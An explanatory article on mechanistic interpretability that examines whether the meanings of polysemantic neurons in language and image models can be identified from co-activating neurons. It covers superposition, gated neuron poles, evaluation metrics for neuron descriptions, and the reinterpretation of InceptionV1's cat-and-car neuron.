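# Whether the meaning of polysemantic neurons can be reliably characterised from the neurons that fire with them

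## Polysemantic neurons and the idea of reading them together

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Many neurons become active on several kinds of input that seem to have nothing in common, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. They hinder mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its internal parts, because an observer cannot tell from a polysemantic neuron's activity alone which kind of input is present. One proposed remedy is to read neurons together, on the idea that the other neurons active at the same moment determine which meaning applies.

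The idea has become more pressing lately, because if researchers are to study neurons again, they need to work out what the ambiguous ones mean. For some years, much of the field studied learned substitutes for neurons because they thought the neurons themselves were too muddled to explain. Then Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computation about as sparsely as one of the main substitutes does. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, presenting neurons as units that researchers can describe concisely and whose firing they can predict.

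### What a neuron does

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model keeps a list of a few thousand numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads these numbers and updates them by adding its output to them. Each layer includes a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), whose hidden units are the model's neurons. Much of the evidence on this question comes from Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons in each of its 34 layers and a residual stream of 2,560 numbers.

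A neuron compares the incoming state with one or more fixed directions, and the comparison gives a single number, its activation. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, its write vector, to the residual stream, multiplied by that activation. The output of the whole block is the sum of these additions, which *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) puts as

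$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{h})=\sum_i a_i(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the incoming state, $a_i(\mathbf{h})$ the activation of neuron $i$, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ its write vector. Training fixes $\mathbf{v}_i$, so only $a_i$ varies from token to token. It follows that a neuron active on two unrelated kinds of input adds the same vector in both cases, perhaps at different strengths. Apart from the strength, nothing in its own output separates the two cases. Whatever separates them has to be somewhere else in the network.

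*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains why neurons are more worth studying than arbitrary directions in the network's state. One could transform the residual stream with any invertible matrix, undo the change in the weights that read from it, and have an equivalent model, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which rules out that kind of transformation and gives the network some incentive to line concepts up with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

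Most of the time a neuron's activation is close to zero. It fires at a token (or image patch) when its activation there passes a stated threshold. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) count a neuron as active when it is among the strongest in its layer at that token, usually the top 32, 64 or 128, because activations in some models grow tenfold from early to late layers and no single cutoff suits every layer. The choice of threshold affects how polysemantic a neuron looks. In one test, a language model had to identify which of two units an excerpt came from. It did about as well with neurons as with learned features when it saw only the strongest firings, but noticeably worse with neurons when the excerpts came from the whole range of activations.

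### Gated neurons and their two poles

In the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families the neurons are gated. A gated neuron compares the incoming state $x$ with two directions and obtains two numbers, a gate value $g = W_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ and a second value $u = W_{\text{up}}\cdot x$. Its activation is

$$a=\sigma(g)\,u$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth function that stays near zero for negative $g$ and near $g$ itself for large positive $g$. A strong firing therefore almost always has a positive gate value, and in that regime $a$ is roughly the product $gu$, with the sign of $u$.

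Since $gu=\tfrac14\left[(u+g)^2-(u-g)^2\right]$, a large positive activation means that the state lies along the sum of the two directions, and a large negative one means that it lies along their difference, $W_{\text{gate}}-W_{\text{up}}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that the sum and the difference are close to perpendicular, so the inputs that drive the activation strongly up have little in common with those that drive it strongly down. They also report that strong firings are about equally common on the two sides. A positive activation adds the write vector, and a negative one subtracts it. It therefore makes sense to treat the two sides as separate units, or poles, and to write the positive pole of neuron 5039 as 5039⁺. Combining the poles would make almost any gated neuron look polysemantic for reasons unrelated to how the network stores concepts.

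*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" when its activation is negative. It does this after a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and after a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. The prompts that activate the neuron seem unrelated, but it promotes the same token after both. A neuron's "meaning" can refer to what activates it or to what it promotes, and some of the disagreement about polysemantic neurons comes from people using the word in these different senses.

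### Polysemanticity and superposition

A polysemantic neuron fires on several kinds of input with no evident shared meaning. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on the image classifier ResNet50, in which one neuron was highly active on pictures of lipstick and of wild boars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that fired on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such inputs may still share a meaning that observers have missed, and the most famous example, a neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars, is now disputed on that ground.

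The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own overlapping combination of neurons. Elhage and colleagues note that a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Giving each concept an almost perpendicular direction lets the network store more concepts, but any concept that is present then makes others look faintly present too. This interference is low when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few are present at once. When concepts were dense, a toy network with two dimensions and five concepts learned to store only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

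Superposition makes it seem natural to read neurons together. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a popular account, gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Each neuron alone could mean either of two things, and a second active neuron determines which.

But polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one theory of it, a distinction that *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* draws at length. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example of polysemanticity without superposition. If there are as many perpendicular concept directions as neurons and they are rotated, every neuron responds to several concepts although the directions do not overlap. Another example, from Bricken and colleagues, is a single on-off neuron in a model that must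 predict the next token from one of four mutually exclusive, equally common features. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the prediction loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2\approx0.69$, so training favours the ambiguous neuron. They argue that the same pressure operates in any network so sparse that one neuron fires at a time. In such a network, the proposal could not draw on other neurons in the layer, since none would be active.

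Researchers now disagree about whether MLP neurons are in superposition at all. Cammarata's informal research essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image model that convinced much of the field. His preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, quoted in *I Can See Everything*, classifies roughly 90% of poles as having one main job, about 7% as having two related jobs, and 2–4% as not yet understood. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts something like superposition in the residual stream but expects that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise from interference. If they are right, fewer neurons need disambiguating than people thought, but researchers would still need a way to disambiguate the rest.

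### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The learned substitutes matter here partly as rivals to reading neurons together and partly as tools for doing it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x}\approx\mathbf{b}+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations, $\mathbf{b}$ a constant, $\mathbf{d}_i$ the direction of dictionary entry $i$ (usually called a feature), and $f_i$ its strength, which is zero for most entries on any one input. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total strength of the features. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

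A transcoder is similar in form to an autoencoder, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and has to reproduce the layer's output. It therefore imitates the layer's computation instead of re-describing its result. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders because a typical autoencoder feature combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes tracing a circuit through all of them unmanageable. Each transcoder feature has a direction it responds to and a direction it writes, as a pole does, so the two can be compared directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features closely matching a single neuron in both directions account for more than half of all feature activity in the late layers of most transcoders they examined. A feature that is active on only some of a neuron's firings is also useful as a tool, because it picks out a candidate group of those firings.

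### Which other neurons

A co-activation pattern is the set of other neurons active when a given neuron fires, sometimes including how strongly each is active. "Other neurons" can refer to three populations, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

In the most literal sense, the neurons that fire with a polysemantic neuron are those active in the same layer at the same token. Neurons in a layer all compute their activations in parallel from the same incoming state, and none of them affects another. The other neurons' activity therefore gives further information about that shared state, but it does not explain why the polysemantic neuron fired.

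Upstream neurons, those in earlier layers, do explain why a polysemantic neuron fires. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) splits a polysemantic neuron into several "virtual" neurons, one for each circuit that leads to it. *DUNE* (2026) also assumes that distinct concepts reach a neuron through different upstream neurons. If a neuron fires on dogs, violins and oceans, the patterns of contribution from earlier neurons should then fall into three clusters. This approach measures how much each earlier neuron contributed, so it excludes neurons that were merely active at the time. In a language model, a contributing neuron may also have fired at an earlier token, because attention carries information from one position to another.

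Downstream neurons are those that respond to what the neuron added. They receive the sum of many outputs, so other neurons can cancel what a given neuron contributes. *RACE* (2026) notes that a neuron can be strongly active and still contribute little to the net output of its layer. An observer might perfectly sort a neuron's firings by which neurons fire alongside it. That distinction, though real in the data, would have no effect on the model's later computation if later layers treated all the firings alike.

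### The hypothesis

Shabalin and Piotrowski state the proposal for neurons in the same layer. Citing earlier work, they start from the claim that a polysemantic neuron's high-magnitude activations split into coherent clusters, each representing a concept. One of the works they cite, *NeuronScope* (2026), broke descriptions of what triggers a neuron in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B into small semantic pieces and found that the pieces formed several well-separated clusters. This supports the claim that the clusters are coherent but gives no evidence about other neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski add the conjecture that each cluster is "identifiable by a small set of co-activating neurons".

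Written out, the hypothesis has two parts. Take all the strong firings of one pole.

1. They divide into groups $G_1,\dots,G_m$, and the firings within a group share a meaning.
2. For each group $G_j$ there is a small set $S_j$ of other neurons in the layer whose activity identifies a firing as belonging to $G_j$.

The sets may overlap, and in the main test "small" means four. The groups might be coherent but take hundreds of neurons to tell apart, or a few neurons might pick out groups with no coherent meaning. If the groups are coherent and a few neurons can tell them apart, the common, interpretable concepts in an MLP's computation would be sparse combinations of neurons.

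The example that motivated the conjecture comes from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, on a prompt that asks for a translation of the Russian word for "red". Three poles fire on the Russian word. In other text, 5039⁺ fires on "red" and "transparent", 7405⁺ on colour words and the word "color", and 10102⁺ on words that sound alike, such as "ted", "teddy" and "red". Red is what the three have in common, though none of them is specific to it. Switching neurons off gave some evidence that the first two together push the model towards its answer. The paper describes the evidence from this prompt as weak.

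The hypothesis is that the neurons firing alongside a polysemantic neuron show which of its meanings applies, much as the rest of a sentence shows whether "bank" means a lender or a riverside. The analogy is limited, because a reader already knows what "river" and "loan" mean, whereas the neighbouring neurons may be as ambiguous as the one in question, as all three are in the "red" example. There is also no dictionary that lists a neuron's senses beforehand, so the number of senses found depends partly on the method used to sort the firings. Ambiguity in the language can also be mistaken for ambiguity in the neuron. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) separates neurons whose average activation differs between the two senses of a word by more than two standard deviations from neurons that respond to the word whatever its sense. A neuron of the second kind, which fires on "bank" in articles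 about both finance and fishing, has a single meaning, which is the word itself.

Shabalin and Piotrowski present this as a hypothesis, and their own tests support it only in part. It covers only strong firings, and they expect some of those to remain unexplained because, in their experience, some fit no identifiable theme. They also do not work out exactly how a set of neurons firing together would determine a concept, or how to understand diffuse combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons, which could distinguish a neuron's meanings where no small set does.

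## What a reliable characterisation would have to do

The hypothesis combines three claims, and evidence for one can easily look like evidence for another. The grouping claim is that a neuron's firings divide into the right groups, one for each meaning. The description claim is that each group has a correct description. The assignment claim is that a rule can place a new firing in its group using only the other active neurons.

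### How the claims come apart

A pole might fire on words for red and words for transparency. A method could separate the two kinds of firing perfectly but describe the red group as "colour words". That description would be wrong, because the neuron does not fire on "green". If instead a person reading the text could easily sort and describe both groups, but the same neighbouring neurons fired in both, only the assignment claim would fail.

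A rule can also assign firings to groups reliably even when the groups don't match the neuron's meanings. Suppose a neuron fires for both red and transparency, and the neurons that fire with it reliably indicate whether the text is English or Russian. A rule based on those neurons could sort new firings by language almost without error, but each group would contain both red and transparency firings.

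A correct description doesn't even require groups. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) notes that a popular model of polysemanticity treats a neuron as responding to one concept *or* another, so "red or transparent" could be a complete description of when this pole fires. That description would predict the firings well, but it wouldn't provide a way to tell from the neighbouring neurons which of the two had occurred.

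Which groups are "right" depends partly on how finely one divides meanings. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning if the standard is "mammals" and two if it is species. The audit of Qwen3-32B quoted in *I Can See Everything* counts a pole as having one main job even if it has small related offshoots, and a stricter standard would count fewer such poles. Some clustering methods need the number of groups in advance, while the algorithm in *DUNE* infers it from the data.

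The test can also be circular. If a method forms its groups by clustering co-activation patterns, a rule based on those patterns will recover the groups, so the useful test is whether the members of each group share a meaning. If the method forms its groups from the text instead, correctly assigning cases to them from the co-active neurons is evidence for the hypothesis.

### Input-side and output-side meaning

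A neuron's "meaning" can be what makes it fire (its input-side meaning) or what it contributes to the output (its output-side meaning). *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business competition and promotes words related to war. Together, the two sides suggest war in a commercial or social setting, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Sometimes only one side is simple. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature that makes the model output words about reputation but has no simple interpretation in terms of its inputs.

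Gur-Arieh and colleagues test the input and output sides separately. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passes if the first five produce higher average activation. In the output test, they amplify the unit while its model generates text, do the same with two random units, and have a judge model pick which of the three sets of text matches the description. Descriptions built from activating inputs typically did better on the input test and worse on the output test. Combining evidence from both sides generally gave the best results.

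Oikarinen and colleagues write the distinction as a formula, in which the network's output is

$$f(x)=h\big(a_k(x),\,a_{\neg k}(x)\big)$$

where $a_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$, $a_{\neg k}$ the activations of all the other neurons in its layer, and $h$ the rest of the network. (In a transformer, the residual stream also carries information past the layer.) An input-side description approximates how $a_k$ depends on $x$. An output-side description approximates how the output changes when $a_k$ changes.

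The neuron's contribution to the output can depend on the other neurons, because they are an argument of $h$. An experiment that only uses the other neurons to infer the kind of input doesn't show that they change the neuron's effect.

### Five demands

A reliable characterisation has to predict new firings, cover most of them, stay the same when the analysis is repeated, do better than a null model, and pick out a distinction that the model uses. The following example uses invented numbers to show how to measure the first two.

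One pole of a neuron fires 10,000 times in some text. Of these firings, 6,000 belong to a "red" group, 3,000 to a "transparency" group and 1,000 to no clear group. The description "red" fits 5,400 of the 6,000 firings in its group and none of the other 4,000. It also fits 1,800 tokens on which the neuron does not fire.

Prediction has two parts. Let $G$ be the group of firings and $D$ the set of all tokens that the description fits. Recall is the share of the group that the description fits, and precision is the share of fitting tokens at which the neuron fires as described:

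$$\text{recall}=\frac{|G\cap D|}{|G|}=\frac{5{,}400}{6{,}000}=0.9$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|G\cap D|}{|D|}=\frac{5{,}400}{5{,}400+1{,}800}=0.75$$

Both figures have to be measured on text that was not used to write the description. Some researchers swap the two names because they treat the neuron as a predictor of the concept, rather than the concept as a predictor of the neuron.

The recall of 0.9 also depends on the grouping. Across all 10,000 firings, "red" has a recall of only 0.54. If a researcher defined the group as whichever firings the description fits, recall would be 1 by construction. So high recall within a group means little unless something other than the description determines which firings belong to it.

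The assignment rule's precision and recall must be measured separately, and only on tokens where the neuron fires, so the 1,800 silent tokens don't count. A rule that called every firing "red" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.6 for that group without using the co-active neurons at all. A precision of 0.6 is therefore no evidence that those neurons carry information about the meaning.

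Coverage is the share of all firings that the characterisation accounts for. If both "red" and "transparency" have descriptions, the groups they describe contain

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{6{,}000+3{,}000}{10{,}000}=0.9$$

of the firings. A stricter count would include only the firings that a description actually fits. If "transparency" fitted 2,700 of its 3,000 firings, the stricter coverage would be $(5{,}400+2{,}700)/10{,}000=0.81$. Coverage matters because a method can raise its precision and recall by discarding the firings it finds hard. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raises a related worry in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*: researchers may make sense of some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. The denominator matters too, since 90% of the strongest firings may be a small share of all the times the neuron is active.

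Stability means that a new run, dataset or reasonable setting gives the same groups. One can take every pair of firings and find the share $A$ on which two runs agree, either by putting the pair together or by keeping it apart. Some agreement arises by chance. Two unrelated random sortings into groups of 60%, 30% and 10% would agree on about half of all pairs. A corrected measure is

$$\text{stability}=\frac{A-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

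where $A_0$ is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Descriptions can be unstable as well. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure this by resampling the test data with replacement, choosing the best concept again each time, and counting how often each concept wins. They also bound the sampling error. For a proportion that researchers estimate from $n$ relevant examples, the error exceeds

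$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at most $\delta$. With 100 firings and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 0.14, so a measured recall of 0.9 might really be 0.76. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidate descriptions on the same 100 firings widens it to about 0.23, because with so many candidates some will look good by luck. The relevant examples are especially scarce for rare concepts. When Yan and colleagues simulated a concept present in one input in a thousand, estimates of how often the neuron fires on the concept were much less accurate than estimates of how often its firings contain the concept.

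A stable characterisation can still be wrong. The coverage guarantee that Yan and colleagues prove for their resampling method assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and beats the others by some margin. If the right concept is missing, the method may return the same wrong one every time.

Difference from a null model is the gap between the score on the real neuron and the score that the same method obtains where there is no learned meaning to find:

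$$\Delta=s_{\text{real}}-s_{\text{null}}$$

Even when data has no meaningful groups, clustering algorithms can return clusters and language models can write plausible descriptions. Rules that combine several neurons especially need to be compared with rules built from randomly chosen neurons. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.69 for a linear rule trained on 16 randomly chosen neurons, against 0.73 for one trained on 16 neurons whose descriptions matched the concept.

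Causal relevance means that the model uses the distinction between the groups. Take a "red" firing $x_r$ and a "transparency" firing $x_t$, and let $M$ measure how strongly the model favours a continuation about transparency over one about red. Now run the model on $x_r$, but give the co-active neurons $S$ the activations they had on $x_t$. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give a measure for swaps of this kind, which for a single pair is

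$$C=\frac{M(x_r;\,S\leftarrow x_t)-M(x_r)}{M(x_t)-M(x_r)}$$

A value near 1 means the swap transferred most of the difference in behaviour between the two inputs, and a value near 0 means it transferred very little of it. The ratio is erratic when the two inputs already produce similar behaviour. With polysemantic neurons, the co-active neurons also have their own write vectors, so they could shift the output independently of the neuron being studied. Repeating the swap with that neuron switched off would help separate its effect from theirs.

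### What published evaluations require

The definitions of precision and recall used above come from Huang and colleagues, who applied them to whole neurons. They examined descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. In what they call the observational mode, a description stands for a set of strings, and they test whether the neuron fires on all and only those strings. One set of test sentences contains strings that fit the description, to find any on which the neuron does not fire. The other contains strings on which the neuron fires, to find any that the description does not cover.

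Huang and colleagues tested descriptions that had already scored at least 0.8 under an earlier procedure, in which GPT-4 predicted a neuron's activations from its description and researchers correlated the predictions with the real values. Precision was still only 0.64 and recall 0.50. To explain how this can happen, they use the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The earlier procedure used ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If a proportion $p$ of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is $1-(1-p)^5\approx5p$. For $p=0.1\%$ that is about 0.5%, so the wrong description would almost always get a perfect score.

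Some descriptions are too vague to test properly. For example, it is unclear whether "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which doesn't specify how close the relation must be.

In their intervention mode, Huang and colleagues test whether the neuron plays a causal role in the model's use of the concept. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, sets of neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions of them changed the output about as often as random sets did.

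Oikarinen and colleagues asked which scores can be trusted. They illustrate the problem using a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" gets a perfect recall of 1 because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, and "dog" gets a precision of 1 because the neuron fires on every dog. Only "pet" gets a perfect score on intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

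From this they built two sanity checks. The missing labels test removes half of a correct concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of labels by adding random inputs, which makes it too broad. A trustworthy score should fall both times. Oikarinen and colleagues passed a score if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in each test, on real units from vision and language models and on idealised ones. Only five of the 18 scores they tried passed. The results for real units include:

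| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| AUC (how well the description ranks firing inputs above silent ones) | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| Correlation, half top firings and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
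| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passes |
| AUPRC (precision and recall over all thresholds) | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |

Accuracy barely distinguishes a useful description from an empty one, mainly because most neurons are silent on most inputs. If the invented text above contained 10 million tokens, a description that never fitted anything would be wrong only at the 10,000 firings, so it would be 99.9% accurate. The description "red" would be 99.94% accurate.

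The recall result is a problem for the very common practice of judging a description by whether it fits a neuron's strongest firings. This measures only recall, so it rewards descriptions that are too broad. The practice persists partly because it is expensive to have people rate inputs that don't make the neuron fire. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) reduces the cost by showing raters the most informative inputs, which it reports is about 30 times cheaper than sampling uniformly.

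Oikarinen and colleagues treat their checks as necessary but not sufficient. In a further test on units with known functions, plain correlation was the best score for ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones, though most of those units were in a network's final layer and may differ from hidden neurons. *NeuronScope* uses this kind of correlation on held-out data. But these scores compare only the neuron's activations with the concept's labels. They leave out the other neurons, so a good result supports the description claim but does not test the assignment claim.

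A single score can also hide what has gone wrong. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four:

- Clarity measures whether text written from the description activates the unit.
- Responsiveness measures whether natural text that fits the description activates it more strongly than text that does not.
- Purity measures whether strong activations are exclusive to the described concept.
- Faithfulness measures whether manipulating the unit makes the concept appear more often in the output.

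One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is described as "belt". It scores well on responsiveness and purity but poorly on clarity, because most text about belts doesn't activate it. Another feature's description captures its main concept, but the feature has low purity, which Puri and colleagues take as a sign of polysemanticity. Among the neurons they sampled from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 10% with the best simulated-activation scores had lower purity than the sample as a whole, so selecting neurons by that score would not have removed the polysemantic ones.

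Barez and colleagues propose the broadest set of requirements, which resembles the five demands. However, they treat comparison with random directions and other baselines as a step in every evaluation instead of a separate dimension. They also require that explanations help people, for example by improving their predictions of what the model will do on new inputs. They acknowledge that any threshold for success may lack theoretical grounding and will have to be calibrated by experiment, so there is no agreed level of precision, coverage or stability at which a characterisation becomes reliable.

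## Whether the separate meanings are really separate

A neuron that fires on cat faces and on the fronts of cars may have two meanings, or one broad meaning that covers both. Only in the first case would the co-active neurons have to show which meaning applies. The number of meanings they must distinguish therefore depends on how finely one divides meanings, and researchers have disagreed openly about that since October 2026.

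Researchers call a neuron *faceted*, rather than polysemantic, when it fires on kinds of input that look different but are all instances of one concept. Cammarata describes a language-model neuron that fires strongly on the Titanic and weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines of the period. It seems fair to call that neuron faceted because the weaker inputs are all related to the ship, but association is a loose standard. Cats and cars are both things people own, so a lenient enough observer could call almost any neuron faceted.

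The stakes can be put in numbers. If a share $p_j$ of a neuron's firings has meaning $j$, then identifying the meaning of one firing takes on average

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j$$

bits of information beyond the fact that the neuron fired. For a neuron that fires equally often on cats and cars, $H=1$. If both count as one meaning, $H=0$. A neuron with 95% of its firings in one main meaning and 5% in a side meaning comes out at about 0.29.

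If a neuron in an image classifier responds to both cats and cars, the network still needs other neurons to distinguish the two, even if "cat or car" is counted as a single meaning. On that reading, the other neurons add information that this neuron never carried, whereas on the two-meaning reading they determine which meaning applies.

### The cat and car neuron

The test case is neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that much early interpretability work examined. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others, made the neuron famous. It describes the neuron as responding to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs, a description that Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes.

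Cammarata withdrew that reading in his October 2026 essay. He had seen the grid of images that activate the neuron many times before, hundreds in all. In a passage that *I Can See Everything* quotes, he recalls wondering for the first time, for a few seconds, what one thing the images might have in common. He concluded that it was a V shape.

His team then re-examined the neuron with better tools. The older evidence relied partly on feature visualisation, in which an algorithm adjusts an image step by step until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. As 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains, the training set contains so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur creep into these synthetic images, and observers then take the neuron for an animal detector. The team adjusted the algorithm so that its images had to follow the activations that real pictures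 produce. They also looked for whatever suppresses the neuron most strongly, and found round things such as balls, wheels and round faces. (A neuron in InceptionV1 can't output a negative number, so its "negative pole", unlike that of a gated neuron, consists of inputs that silence it.)

The further inputs come from 高 and from Hindustan Times. Some of them separate the two readings and some do not:

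| Input | Expected if "cat face or car front" | Expected if "V shape" | What the neuron does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox's face | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| V-shaped flame | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| V-shaped spray from a fireboat | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| Pool table | Silent | Unclear | Fires |
| Dobermann's face | Silent | Unclear | Silent |
| Snail's shell | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The flames and the fireboat are good evidence for the new reading, since neither looks like a cat or a car. The fox is weaker evidence because its face resembles a cat's. The two inputs that don't activate the neuron don't help to choose between the readings, because a neuron for cats and cars wouldn't respond to them either. A cat with a very round face, or a V shape that fails to activate the neuron, would be more useful.

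The dobermann and the pool table also show how loosely the description can be applied. A dobermann has a narrow muzzle and often upright ears, and one could easily have called it pointed if the neuron had fired. A pool table is rectangular, though its edges converge in a photograph. Cat legs, the third item in the 2020 description, don't obviously form a V either. To score the description fairly, someone who hasn't seen the activations would first have to decide which pictures contain a V shape.

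*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in those neurons for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination. After tracing the signals and switching off parts of the circuit, his team concluded, 高 reports, that the "dog" neurons detect an object facing the camera with its two sides symmetrical. They send signals to both the car and the dog classifying circuits. According to *I Can See Everything*, InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such pose neurons, shared between cars, dogs and other objects.

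If the tracing is right, this second case seems to me stronger than the V shape, because it draws on what later neurons do with the signal as well as on finding a phrase that fits the pictures.

### Recursive generalization

In some odd mixtures, the meanings share no common property. Cammarata explains most of these by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new meanings during training that branch off from its earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", which contains them, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but does not contain "iy".

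高 describes a longer chain of meanings in an image neuron. The chain starts with rapeseed flowers, spreads to other yellow things by colour and to round things by shape, then goes from flower fields to the dogs in them, and eventually reaches broccoli. An observer who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the neuron's meanings were unrelated.

Each step in such a chain links similar things, but the two ends needn't be similar. "iy" resembles "diy" in spelling, and "diy" resembles "do it yourself" in meaning, but "iy" and "do it yourself" are alike in neither spelling nor meaning. So the chain explains how the two came to share a neuron without giving them a shared meaning, and the neuron's activation still doesn't show which of them is present.

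Cammarata partly accepts this. *I Can See Everything* quotes him as saying that a neuron with two or three meanings should count as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, and that the grouping probably wasn't a problem for the network because the meanings are similar from its point of view. That may be true, but it is a claim about how later layers use the firings, and a plausible history of how the neuron developed can't establish it.

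Recursive generalization would nevertheless make the co-activation hypothesis easier to test than superposition would. Under superposition, the groupings are more or less arbitrary, and another training run could have arranged them differently. If groupings instead follow chains of resemblance, researchers can trace a neuron through training and see each group of firings appear. This gives them a list of groups that does not depend on the co-active neurons.

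### The case against superposition

Cammarata argues more broadly that networks learn only by grouping similar things together, and that they don't start packing unrelated things together when they run out of neurons. The argument rests on four premises.

1. The original examples of superposition were misreadings.
2. Better architecture and better tools make most apparent mixtures disappear.
3. A network that is short of neurons learns broader concepts.
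4. The mixtures that remain are chains of related things.

From these he concludes that researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them. In the steps that *I Can See Everything* quotes, he adds that this work goes better with modern models than most people expect. He also says it gets easier as more neurons are explained, because each explanation constrains its neighbours. The final step is that this might be most of what interpretability needs, which he labels highly speculative.

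On the original examples, he points out that *Zoom In* showed only one circuit of the relevant kind and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second. This removes much of the historical evidence, but superposition may still occur elsewhere. The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained do store more concepts than they have dimensions.

Cammarata supports the second premise with a result from InceptionV1. When researchers first studied the model, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer (5%, by one estimate). After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. Poor learning in deep layers could therefore produce what looks like superposition. The 99–100% figure depends on what counts as easily interpretable, but a loose standard alone seems unlikely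 to explain such a large change.

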